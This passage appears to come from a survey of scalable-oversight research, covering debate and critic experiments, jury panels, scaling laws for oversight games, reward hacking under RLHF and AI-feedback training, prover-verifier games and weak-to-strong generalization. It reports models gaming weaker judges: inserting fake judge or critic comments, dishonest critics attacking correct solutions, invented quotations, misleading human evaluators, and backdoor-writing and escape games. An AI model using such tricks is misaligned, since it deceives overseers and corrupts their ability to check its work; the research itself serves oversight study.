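Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions that held in the first three pairings and failed in the others. First, the critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. Even a good critic adds nothing if the judge is equally good, and in the last two pairings their scores were nearly the same. Second, the judge must check the critic's claims. In the last two pairings, judges checked less when there was a critic and tended to summarise the critic's view as if it were testimony.

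*When does debate help a weak judge?*, the same researchers' shorter account of the work, describes a case of each kind. In one problem, a program had to build a tree, a structure like a company's organisation chart. Each person on the chart counts themselves and everyone below them, and these counts must add up to a given total. With three people, the lowest possible total is 5: the boss counts three, and two subordinates count one each. The proposer's program wrongly treated a total of 3 as possible. Without a critic, the judge tried the examples that came with the problem, found no mistake and accepted the program. When a critic was included, it explained the lower limit and suggested trying three people with a total of 3. The judge worked out the limit for itself, traced the program on that input and rejected it.

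In the other case, a program worked for every whole number from 1 upwards but not for 0. The critic pointed this out. The judge drew up a table of checks, in which it credited the program with a special rule for 0 that the program didn't contain, and confidently dismissed the objection. The judge could have found the error by tracing a few lines of code.

This kind of failure is easy to overlook. Recchia and colleagues point out in *FindTheFlaws* that most studies of such methods record whether the judge reached the right verdict, but far fewer record whether a judge who rejected a flawed solution found the actual flaw.

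In the three pairings where debate helped, judges accepted 7 to 10 fewer of every 100 incorrect solutions than in consultancy, and rejected correct ones about as often. The proposer's defence of its own solution made judges more willing to accept it whether or not it was correct, and the critic counteracted this. Unlike CriticGPT, the critics rarely invented flaws. When they were wrong, they had mostly approved bad solutions, so a judge who followed them was unlikely to reject a good one.

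Removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference in these three pairings. Judges who saw only the solution and the critic's first message reached the same verdict as judges of the full debate in 94–99% of cases. In theory, each extra round lets the judge settle harder questions by narrowing the dispute down to something the judge can check. The critic in the tree problem did this in one step by naming an input. Later messages could only repeat or dispute the point, and the judge had already traced the program. In the last two pairings, more rounds could add little because the critic knew no more than the judge. Kenton and colleagues likewise found no significant difference between one round and three.

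The size of the gains is less certain than it appears in the table. In the first pairing, the instructions had made judges too sceptical in consultancy, and with simpler instructions the gain fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points. Elasky and colleagues didn't repeat the logic experiments with the simpler instructions. We also can't tell from this study which condition matters more, because there were only five pairings and the same two failed both conditions. The three successful pairings also used the most capable models, so both conditions may be signs of general ability.

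The critics gave their honest opinions. Judges who heard a good critic scored within three points of the critic's own macro-F1. That is a good result when the critic is trying to help, but the experiment doesn't show how the same judges would respond to a critic trying to mislead them.

### Judges who start with the wrong belief

Judges already have opinions on many real questions, unlike on an obscure science fiction story, and an adviser could exploit those opinions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical of those views, to judge whether specific claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. The debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4o that could read and cite reference sources.

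| | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64% | 71% | 63% | 56% |
| Sceptical | 62% | 69% | 59% | 64% |
| All | 63% | 70% | 61% | 60% |

Debate raised accuracy by seven points in both groups. Rahman and colleagues also report that mainstream judges were 15 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, but half of that difference arose because consultancy lowered their accuracy.

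Judges were more likely to believe a consultant who was right than one who was wrong, but a single wrong consultant still convinced them in most cases. They ended up with the right answer 84% of the time when the consultant was right and only 37% of the time when the consultant was wrong. Half of the judges who started with the right answer gave it up after a consultant argued against it.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and chose again. The researchers collected 507 human judgments across five experiments. One pair of statements was about US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. The policy restricted an existing market, but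 someone who believes that no such aircraft ever existed will tend to assume it was about exploratory research.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the debate experiment, a statistically significant gain. In the consultancy experiment, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance.

The low starting accuracy largely results from the design. Carro and colleagues arranged for about half the participants to hold a true general belief about the topic and half a false one, and wrote the statements so that each belief favoured one of them. This puts starting accuracy near 50%, however hard the questions are. The design let the researchers see whether debate corrects people who are wrong without misleading those who are right, but it also means that the 41.3% starting accuracy does not measure what people know about science.

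After reading the debate, judges chose the correct answer from two options only 57.6% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The percentages imply a group of about 92 people, who would do at least this well about 9% of the time by guessing. The debate group also started ten points lower than the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. The experiment is better evidence that debate moved people toward the correct answers than that it made them good judges.

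A judge could refuse to decide when unsure. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, judges were at least 85% confident in only 28% of their judgments after a debate, and 75% of those were right. People who could rely on quotes did much better in Khan and colleagues' experiment. They were at least 75% confident on about two-thirds of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were right.

Language models gave mixed results as judges. Without any instruction about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% accuracy after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85% to 79%, though that drop may be due to chance. The much smaller Gemma 3 4B dropped from 72% to 48%. The larger models already knew most of the answers, so debate could improve their accuracy only a little and could still mislead them. When the researchers instructed models to hold true or false beliefs, GPT-4o and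 Gemini 2.5 Pro improved significantly, but most models didn't.

### Juries

Several judges might do better together if individual judges remain unreliable after a debate. Carro and colleagues took majority votes among groups of human judges. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after. With votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after. These are the highest final scores for people in the study.

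Most of that improvement came from the debate, though. Individual judges in the same data were right 61.3% of the time after reading it, so simple voting added only about one percentage point and weighted voting about four. If three judges with that accuracy made independent errors, their majority would be right about 67% of the time. The judges often made the same mistakes, probably because they had read the same kind of arguments and many shared the same false belief.

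Discussion didn't help the human judges. Groups of two to four people talked for up to ten minutes after the debate, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

Panels of language models could be worse than individual judges. The panels tested had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, and the majority started with true beliefs in half of them and false beliefs in the rest. Requiring a panel to agree lowered its accuracy from 49% to 44%. When judges discussed the question without having to agree, a judge who alone held the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, compared with 18% for a judge who alone held the wrong one. Lower confidence doesn't explain this difference, because the judges who started with true beliefs were more confident.

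Panels of different models showed the opposite tendency: lone wrong judges were more likely to switch to the majority's answer. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member mixed panels from 58% to 64%. Moving from three judges to seven made no significant difference in any kind of panel. A human who wants a second opinion from an AI system is therefore probably better off asking a different model than asking more copies of the first.

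### What the judge could check

These results fit together fairly well given what the arguments could offer the judges. In Khan and colleagues' debates, software guaranteed that quotes were genuine, so the judges only had to read them, and debate raised human accuracy by 28 percentage points. In Parrish and colleagues' experiments, the judges already had the key passages, so the arguments could add only interpretation, and they did not improve accuracy.

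Judges who saw everything showed the same pattern on the code and logic problems. Checking an objection such as "try three people and a total of 3" takes far less skill than solving the original problem. Such objections helped judges who traced the input but not those who treated them as opinions. Many of Kenton and colleagues' questions probably didn't allow such an easy check. If two debaters disagree about a step in a difficult chemistry argument, a judge who doesn't know the chemistry has to guess who is right.

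In Carro and colleagues' debates, the judge had no trusted source text for either side's factual claims. The human judges became more accurate, perhaps because the true account was more coherent, but they remained far less accurate than people who could rely on quotes.

This explanation comes after the fact, and the experiments differ in other ways. For example, Khan and colleagues' judges had weeks of practice, while each of Carro and colleagues' participants judged only one debate. If the explanation is right, a critic should help the club player by showing that the engine's rook move leads to a forced loss in three moves, because the player can go through those moves on the board. Warning that the move will weaken the pawns thirty moves later probably won't help, even if the critic is right.

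### Wider gaps in ability

Most of these studies compare a few judges and debaters. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how oversight changes as the gap grows. They measured it in Elo points, a scale from chess on which the difference between two players' ratings predicts their results:

expected score of the weaker player = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(gap ÷ 400)).

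A player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%. The researchers measured general ability using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. They then had models play four games in which one side, the guard, tries to keep the other in check, and rated each model separately as a guard and as an opponent. In the debate game, the guard is the judge.

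General ability doesn't help both sides equally. In the debate game, stronger models were better judges, but stronger debaters were no better at getting past a judge. In a game where one model hid malicious behaviour in a program, the attackers gained more from general ability than the guards did. Stronger attackers more often wrote backdoors that worked, though they were no better at hiding them.

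Engels and colleagues used these trends to estimate the success of nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a still stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so adding intermediate models helps only if it makes each step much safer. Suppose a guard has a 400-point advantage over an opponent of equal general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point to a model's skill in either role. Against an opponent 400 points stronger, the guard has a 50% chance of success. With one model in between, each step covers 200 points and has a 76% chance, so both steps succeed 58% of the time. With three models in between, the chance that all four steps succeed falls to 52%.

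With the best number of steps for each game, they estimate these chances of success across a general gap of 400 points:

| Game | What the guard has to do | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find a hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot malicious code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

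The overseer's chances of success in all four games fall further as the overseen model gets stronger. Debate has the highest figure, at 51.7%, but a judge who guessed at random would be right 50% of the time, so the judge has almost no skill left. In the other games, an overseer who acted at random would almost never win, so the lower figures there may reflect more real ability than the debate figure does.

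These numbers extend straight lines fitted to current models to stronger ones, although the researchers' own theory predicts that skill at a game eventually levels off. Chatbot Arena ratings partly reflect which answers people like. The models deceived only because the researchers told them to. The researchers also treat the steps as independent and assume that a model that passes one step can be trusted in the next. If an overseer wrongly approved a deceptive model halfway up the chain, that model would become the guard for everything above it.

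## Training experiments in which a stronger model is rewarded by a weaker judge

In the debate experiments above, the judge's verdicts did not affect the debaters. But developers often train language models on such verdicts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people, or a program that imitates their ratings, score a model's answers, and a training algorithm makes the model more likely to give answers like the high-scoring ones. If another AI model does the scoring, the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

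A judge can do well on a fixed set of answers because few of them exploit its blind spots. Training a model to win the judge's approval makes such answers more common, because the judge rewards them. Gaining approval through the judge's errors instead of through better answers is called reward hacking.

### How reward can rise while accuracy falls

Each round of training has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to each question.
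2. The judge scores them.
3. The algorithm adjusts the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely.
4. The adjusted model answers new questions, and the same judge scores those.

Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right, 38% are plainly wrong and 2% are subtly wrong. The judge approves 75% of the right answers (some are hard to follow), 10% of the plainly wrong ones and 90% of the subtly wrong ones, which are in a style it favours. Suppose also each round of training multiplies the share of each kind of answer by its approval rate, then rescales the shares to total 100%.

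| Rounds | Right | Plainly wrong | Subtly wrong | Judge approves | Judge's verdict is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 38% | 2% | 51% | 79% |
| 2 | 94% | 1% | 5% | 75% | 72% |
| 10 | 83% | 0% | 17% | 78% | 64% |
| 20 | 44% | 0% | 56% | 83% | 39% |
| 30 | 11% | 0% | 89% | 88% | 17% |

At first, training mostly removes plainly wrong answers, so the model improves. After that, subtly wrong answers gradually replace right ones because the judge approves subtly wrong answers more often. Anyone who saw only the approval rate would think the model kept improving. The judge treats each kind of answer the same way throughout, but its false acceptance rate rises from 14% to 90% because the wrong answers shift from plainly wrong to subtly wrong.

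In this example, subtly wrong answers would disappear if the judge approved them less often than right ones. But a real model can't solve every question, and on those it can't solve, a subtly wrong answer only has to be approved more often than a plainly wrong one to persist.

False acceptances therefore harm training more than false rejections do. Elasky and colleagues point out that approving a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

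Even without training, choosing answers by a judge's approval can lower their accuracy. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, had a model write up to 20 programs for each of ten programming questions and kept the one the judge liked best. With more programs to choose from, the judge approved the chosen one more often, but it was less likely to be correct. This didn't happen when the judge also heard from a critic.

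### Training that misled people

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether training a model on human approval makes people worse at judging its answers. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators could consult the story but had only three minutes to judge the answer. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether the model's program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

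Collecting human verdicts throughout training would have been too expensive, so the researchers used substitutes. For the stories, they used two reward models, which are models trained to predict human ratings. One was trained on ratings of arguments about stories, and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had usually written only two or three simple tests.

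The table shows how often people approved wrong answers, on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models barely became more accurate. On the stories, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. One of the trained model's wrong programs passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the full set but often failed the evaluator's first test. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained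 model's programs, so lack of effort doesn't explain the result.

But later work casts doubt on whether ordinary training would have this effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that the training program cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward models didn't see the stories. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and the reward could depend only on how convincing an argument sounded.

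Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general preferences as the reward, but used the full stories, a newer model and written reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they shortened the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but the reward hacking didn't return. The missing text therefore explains why the model didn't learn to answer correctly, but it can't fully explain the reward hacking. They didn't rerun the other two settings or repeat the tests with people. They agree that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

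In a reply published in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, the original researchers say that shortened texts are common in training and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. But their own evaluators had the story for three minutes, so the reward model was a weaker judge than the people it stood in for. The experiment is therefore better evidence about judges who can't check an answer at all than about typical human feedback.

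### Adding a critic to the training

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied reward hacking on competition mathematics. They trained a model of the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. Except in one comparison, they used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. The judge was not trained during the experiment and could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The trained model started slightly below that level but soon surpassed it.

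They compared three sources of reward:

- In the single-player baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The reward was the share of votes in favour.
- In the critic version, a critic commented on the solution before the judge voted. If six of the eight votes favoured the solution, the proposer earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The same model played both roles and learned from both.
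- In the ground-truth comparison, a program checked the final answer against the known one and gave a reward of 1 or 0.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

Adding the critic recovered 45% of the performance gap between the baseline and training on known answers (2.1 of 4.7 percentage points).

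More importantly, the baseline's accuracy fell after its peak while the reward kept rising, as in the example above, whereas accuracy with a critic levelled off near its peak. Developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they are likely to train the baseline for too long and end up with a worse model than its 72.6% suggests.

Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth:

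(TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP is the number of right answers the judge approved, TN the wrong answers it rejected, FP the wrong answers it approved, and FN the right answers it rejected. In the numerical example, the measure based on these counts falls from 0.60 at the start to −0.20 after 20 rounds, when the judge's verdicts are worse than random. In the experiment, the measure declined steadily in the baseline but stayed stable for much longer with a critic.

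The baseline model learned to add fake comments from the judge or a critic to its solutions. These appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by 60%. During training, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The proposer trained with a critic didn't develop these tricks, though it still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

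Tricks like these may be easier to learn than mathematics because they work on every problem. When the researchers used only a fifth of the training problems, accuracy on new problems fell most in the version trained on known answers. The ability to get high scores from the judge carried over to new problems more easily.

Two other ideas for making the judge harder to fool didn't work. When the judge compared two solutions instead of voting on one, the model learned to exploit it faster than in the baseline. When the model had to write in short numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly.

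Kenton and colleagues ran the baseline only three times, the critic version four times and the ground-truth comparison once. They estimate a 99.9% probability that the critic version has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They also trained the critic version more slowly, at a quarter of the usual learning rate, and only about half of that training was on writing solutions. These differences may account for part of the delay in reward hacking.

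### Why the critic needed a word limit

The critic can also hack the judge. In preliminary runs with no limit on critique length, the critic's comments grew much longer, and it won on almost every problem because the judge was biased towards longer arguments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report, in a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that the proposer's accuracy collapsed. This is probably because right and wrong solutions get the same reward when the critic always wins, so the proposer has nothing to learn from.

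Kenton and colleagues therefore penalised critiques that exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The limit didn't apply to the critic's reasoning, which the judge never saw. Accuracy held up at all three limits, but at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. A word limit also restricts honest criticism, since some subtle errors take more than 150 words to explain to a weaker judge.

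Even with the limit, the critic wasn't honest. Its instructions in most runs were to confirm correct solutions, but it earned more reward when the judge rejected them. Early in training, it often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning but also quibbled over the wording of problems and wrote in capital letters. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept some dishonesty because they discard the critic after training and keep only the proposer's first answer. They are more concerned that limiting the critic could let subtle flaws through.

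The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to 50 words. The critic then often invented quotations from the solution, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the proposer reply made the judge more reliable and raised accuracy almost to the level of the normal judge without a reply. With the normal judge, a reply made no difference.

In this experiment, the difference in difficulty between checking a solution and producing one was smaller than it might seem. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was right. A solution with a flawed step can still end in the right answer, so a judge who finds a flaw may have to solve the problem again to reach a verdict. In a separate test, the researchers trained critics on known answers. The critics learned to recognise wrong solutions reasonably well, but they were slow to learn how to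 convince the judge of the truth. The judge may therefore limit what even a knowledgeable critic can achieve.

### When accuracy rises but the judge gets worse

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) report that training models to debate significantly improved judges' accuracy, which they say earlier attempts had not done. But they assigned each debater an answer to defend, so the training couldn't teach debaters to choose better answers.

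In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) let the proposer choose its own answer, as Kenton and colleagues did. They trained Qwen3-30B as both proposer and critic on competition mathematics, with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as judge. The proposer became more accurate than one trained without a critic, but less accurate than one trained on known answers.

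In the four-turn version, however, the judge's verdicts became much worse after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in emotive language. It often called the solution correct in its first turn and then attacked it in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply.

The proposer improved even though the judge rejected many right answers, because a proposer can learn from any difference in reward. If the judge approves 20% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, right answers receive four times as much reward on average. The resulting model may be good at mathematics, but the judge's verdicts are of little use to anyone deciding whether to accept a particular solution.

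The two experiments differed in several ways that could explain why only one kept the judge stable:

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Hard for the model at the start | Mostly easy for the model |
| Critique length | Up to 150 words | Up to 768 tokens, roughly 500 words |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Proposer's reasoning | Long private reasoning | Limited to 768 tokens |

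The longer critiques gave the critic more room for rhetoric, which is consistent with the collapse in Kenton and colleagues' runs without a word limit. The easier problems may also have mattered. When most solutions are correct, a critic can win often only by persuading the judge to reject correct ones. The judge's weakness can't be the whole explanation, because Wells and colleagues saw the same trend, more slowly, when Qwen3-30B itself was the judge. They attribute the trend to the game's rules, under which the critic always gains from a rejection and always speaks last. But the critic also spoke last in Kenton and colleagues' main experiment, so speaking last doesn't always undermine the judge. Wells and colleagues base their account on a single run of each version, and they call the results preliminary.

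Researchers also disagree about whether the critic needs training. Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary tests that untrained critics did no better than the baseline. Gould and colleagues found that an untrained critic was enough and that improving it added no significant benefit. But their method chose the best of 20 answers, which puts far less pressure on a judge than thousands of rounds of training, so an untrained critic may be adequate only under mild pressure.

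### Training answers to be easy to check

Prover-verifier games train a model to write answers that a weaker checker can follow, rather than giving the judge a critic to help check them. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows why this might be needed. The researchers rewarded a model only for correct answers to grade-school mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

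Their game repeats three steps:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns from solutions with known answers to give right solutions higher scores than wrong ones.
2. A larger model, the prover, receives instructions to be either helpful or sneaky. When helpful, it earns rewards for right solutions that the verifier finds convincing. When sneaky, it earns them for wrong solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
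3. The new solutions join the training data, and a fresh verifier learns from the mixture.

The verifier learns from the answers that fooled its predecessors, which a frozen judge cannot do. Over several rounds, separately trained attackers needed more and more training to fool it. People also became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, and more of them were correct. The sneaky prover's errors became harder for people to spot, but that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

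The game worked only when the gap in ability was moderate, with the verifier having used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's training compute. Training became unstable when the verifier had used a ten-thousandth. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict the verifier's mistakes.

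The prover trained to write solutions that were easier to check was less accurate, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. It solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correctness, according to *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026). To avoid this loss, Kim and Lee had one model solve the problem and another, the translator, rewrite the solution in a form that a verifier could check, without changing the answer. In their experiments with small models, the solver's solutions were 57.0% accurate and the translator's versions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% in the ordinary prover-verifier game. They didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

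A trained verifier also offers weaker protection than the interactive proofs that inspired the game. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes limits on false acceptance that hold for every possible prover from error rates averaged over a set of tasks. The colour-blind judge who swaps two balls has the first kind of protection, which is stronger. The trained verifier has only been exposed to the provers that its training happened to produce, and a more capable prover might find a flaw that never came up in training.

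The game also needs problems with known answers, both to train the verifier and to decide which of the prover's solutions to reward. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained to write checkable solutions to these problems will also write them when the answers are unknown, as with superhuman recommendations. They didn't test this, and they trained on only one kind of problem.

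## Weak-to-strong generalization: training on a weaker supervisor's labels

In the experiments described so far, a flawed answer did harm when the judge failed to catch it. Weak-to-strong generalization is an attempt to avoid relying on the judge to catch flaws. Suppose a beginner in Italian marks a hundred sentences as correct or incorrect and gets a quarter of them wrong. A fluent speaker who sees the marks will soon realise that the task is to judge grammar, and can then judge new sentences better than the beginner. The speaker already knew Italian and learned from the marks only which task the beginner had in mind.

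Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested whether a strong language model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels learns the intended task despite the wrong labels, or learns to predict what the supervisor would say, mistakes included. If it learns the intended task, it becomes a better judge than the supervisor, who then doesn't have to spot subtly bad answers. The OpenAI researchers hoped that people could eventually use such models to judge the work of other superhuman systems.

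### Three training runs

A small model stood in for the human supervisor and a larger one for the superhuman model. For each task, Burns and colleagues did the following:

1. They trained the small model on half of the data, with the true labels, and had it label the other half.
2. They trained the large model, called the student, on the small model's labels, including the wrong ones.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on the true labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling, meaning roughly the best that this model can do on the task.

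They then calculated how much of the distance from the supervisor to the ceiling the student had covered:

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered 12 of the 20 percentage points between the supervisor and the ceiling model, or 60%. A student that copies its supervisor perfectly recovers 0%, and one that does worse than its supervisor scores below 0%.

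### What the students recovered

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the initial training of the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as that of the smallest. The models did three kinds of task. The language tasks came from 22 public datasets, which the researchers turned into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a proposed answer to a science question is right. In the chess puzzles, the models read the moves of a game so far and had to produce the best next move. In reward modelling, they predicted which of two chatbot answers human raters had preferred.

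| Task | Gap recovered by plain training | Trend as the student got larger |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Over 20% even across very wide gaps, often over 50% for the largest students | Rose |
| Chess puzzles | Over 40% across some small gaps, close to 0% with the smallest supervisors | Fell |
| Reward modelling | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | Roughly flat |

A wider capability gap therefore helped on one task and hurt on another. In chess, some students trained on labels from very weak supervisors solved fewer puzzles than the same model did without any extra training.

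Burns and colleagues improved the chess results by placing two intermediate models between the small model and the final student. The small model labelled puzzles for a slightly larger one, which labelled new puzzles for the next, and so on up to the student. With this method, accuracy kept rising with the size of the final student instead of levelling off. The method helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all in reward modelling.

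On the language tasks, they did much better with a confidence loss, which lets the student hold on to its own opinion. In plain training, the supervisor's label is the target that the student's prediction moves towards. The confidence loss replaces it with a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's probability + α × student's own verdict (0 or 1).

Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a 30% chance of being right and the student gives it 80%, which counts as 1. For the largest students, α rose to 0.75 during training, so the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 83%. Plain training would have pulled the student towards 30%. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students it did slightly worse than plain training, perhaps because they had less useful knowledge to preserve.

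The researchers also made the task somewhat easier by balancing the data so that about half the answers were right and setting the cut-off for the student's verdicts to match. Someone training a model to judge superhuman advice would have to estimate the share of right answers from the supervisor's labels.

### Why preferences were harder

Reward modelling is the task most like judging advice, and Burns and colleagues list its poor results among their open questions. The idea that checking an answer is easier than producing one doesn't explain these results. The reward model only had to compare two finished answers, while the chess model had to find a move, yet recovery was higher in chess when the gap between supervisor and student was small.

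This may be partly because the student lacked a clear idea of what the raters wanted. When the researchers first trained it on the text of the conversations, without showing it which answers the raters preferred, recovery rose by 10 to 20 percentage points. It reached 30–40%, close to the results on the other tasks, when they also stopped training at the best moment, which they could identify only with the true labels.

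A model's pretraining data contains a lot of text that bears on whether a science answer is right, but probably much less about how long or cautious a particular company's raters like an answer to be. To predict those raters' preferences, the student has to learn the task from the labels instead of recognising it from pretraining, so wrong labels do more harm.

It is also unclear what a student should do when its answer differs from a label that records a preference. A patient who chooses a less effective drug because it has milder side effects hasn't made a mistake. A student that "corrects" this label replaces the patient's values with others. Labels about what people want contain both mistakes and real preferences, and a student has no sure way to tell them apart.

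Later methods have improved the answers of models trained under a weaker model's supervision. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026), a small model writes training answers for a larger one, favouring words that became more likely after the small model's own training on preferences. The average gain over the original models was about 16.5% on two benchmarks. Both benchmarks measure how often a judge model prefers the answers, so some of the gain could come from answers that are more appealing but no better.

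### How a student can beat its supervisor

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) proves that a student can improve on its supervisor by the amount it fails to reproduce the supervisor's labels. Suppose a student has to learn the weights of four bottles that it already recognises as identical, so it can only give them all the same weight. Each bottle weighs 100 grams, but the supervisor's labels are 90, 100, 110 and 120. The closest the student can get to these labels is their average, 105.

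The supervisor's average squared error is 150 and the student's is 25. The average squared difference between the student's answers and the labels, called the misfit, is 125, which is exactly how much the student gained. In general, the theorem states that

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit.

In the proof, each complete set of predictions is a point in space, and training moves the student to the reachable point nearest the supervisor's labels. If the truth is also reachable, the lines from the student's point to the labels and to the truth form an angle of at least 90 degrees. Pythagoras's theorem then gives the inequality. The proof requires any blend of two reachable sets of predictions to be reachable too, which is true when training adjusts only the last layer of a network. In Charikar and colleagues' experiments, the gain matched the misfit closely. *Relating Misfit to Gain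 in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification, which includes sorting answers into right and wrong.

Anyone can measure the misfit without knowing the truth, but disagreement with the supervisor shows improvement only if the student's assumptions about the task are sound. If the bottles really weigh 90, 100, 110 and 120 grams, the labels are perfect, and a student that predicts 105 for every bottle is less accurate than its supervisor, with the same misfit of 125.

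A student can also learn something that its supervisor can't. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses a mathematical version of a case in which a weak model recognises dogs by their faces but can't recognise their tails. The weak model guesses when a picture shows only a tail, but labels the picture correctly when it also shows the face. The student can learn what a dog's tail looks like from the pictures that show both. If the training data includes enough of them, the student can then recognise dogs from their tails alone.

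In their experiments, this advantage disappeared if training continued until the student matched every label, because it then had to fit the supervisor's wrong labels too. Burns and colleagues similarly found that when the student was much stronger than its supervisor, accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had been through the data once. As with reward hacking of a judge, the student kept getting better at matching its supervisor's labels while getting worse at the task. On the language tasks, stopping when accuracy peaked would have raised recovery by about 15 percentage points, but finding that peak requires true labels.

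The number of labels also matters. Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, study a simplified classification problem in which the supervisor's labels are barely better than coin flips. The student could copy the supervisor exactly, but the true pattern stands out more clearly in the student's representation of the data. Wu and Sahai prove that with enough labels, the student's accuracy approaches 100%, and that with too few, it is no better than guessing. The proof describes the limit for ever larger problems, so the shift in accuracy should be more gradual in real models. They also expect an imitation regime, in which many labels let the student copy the supervisor's mistakes, but they haven't proved that it exists.

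### Random and systematic errors

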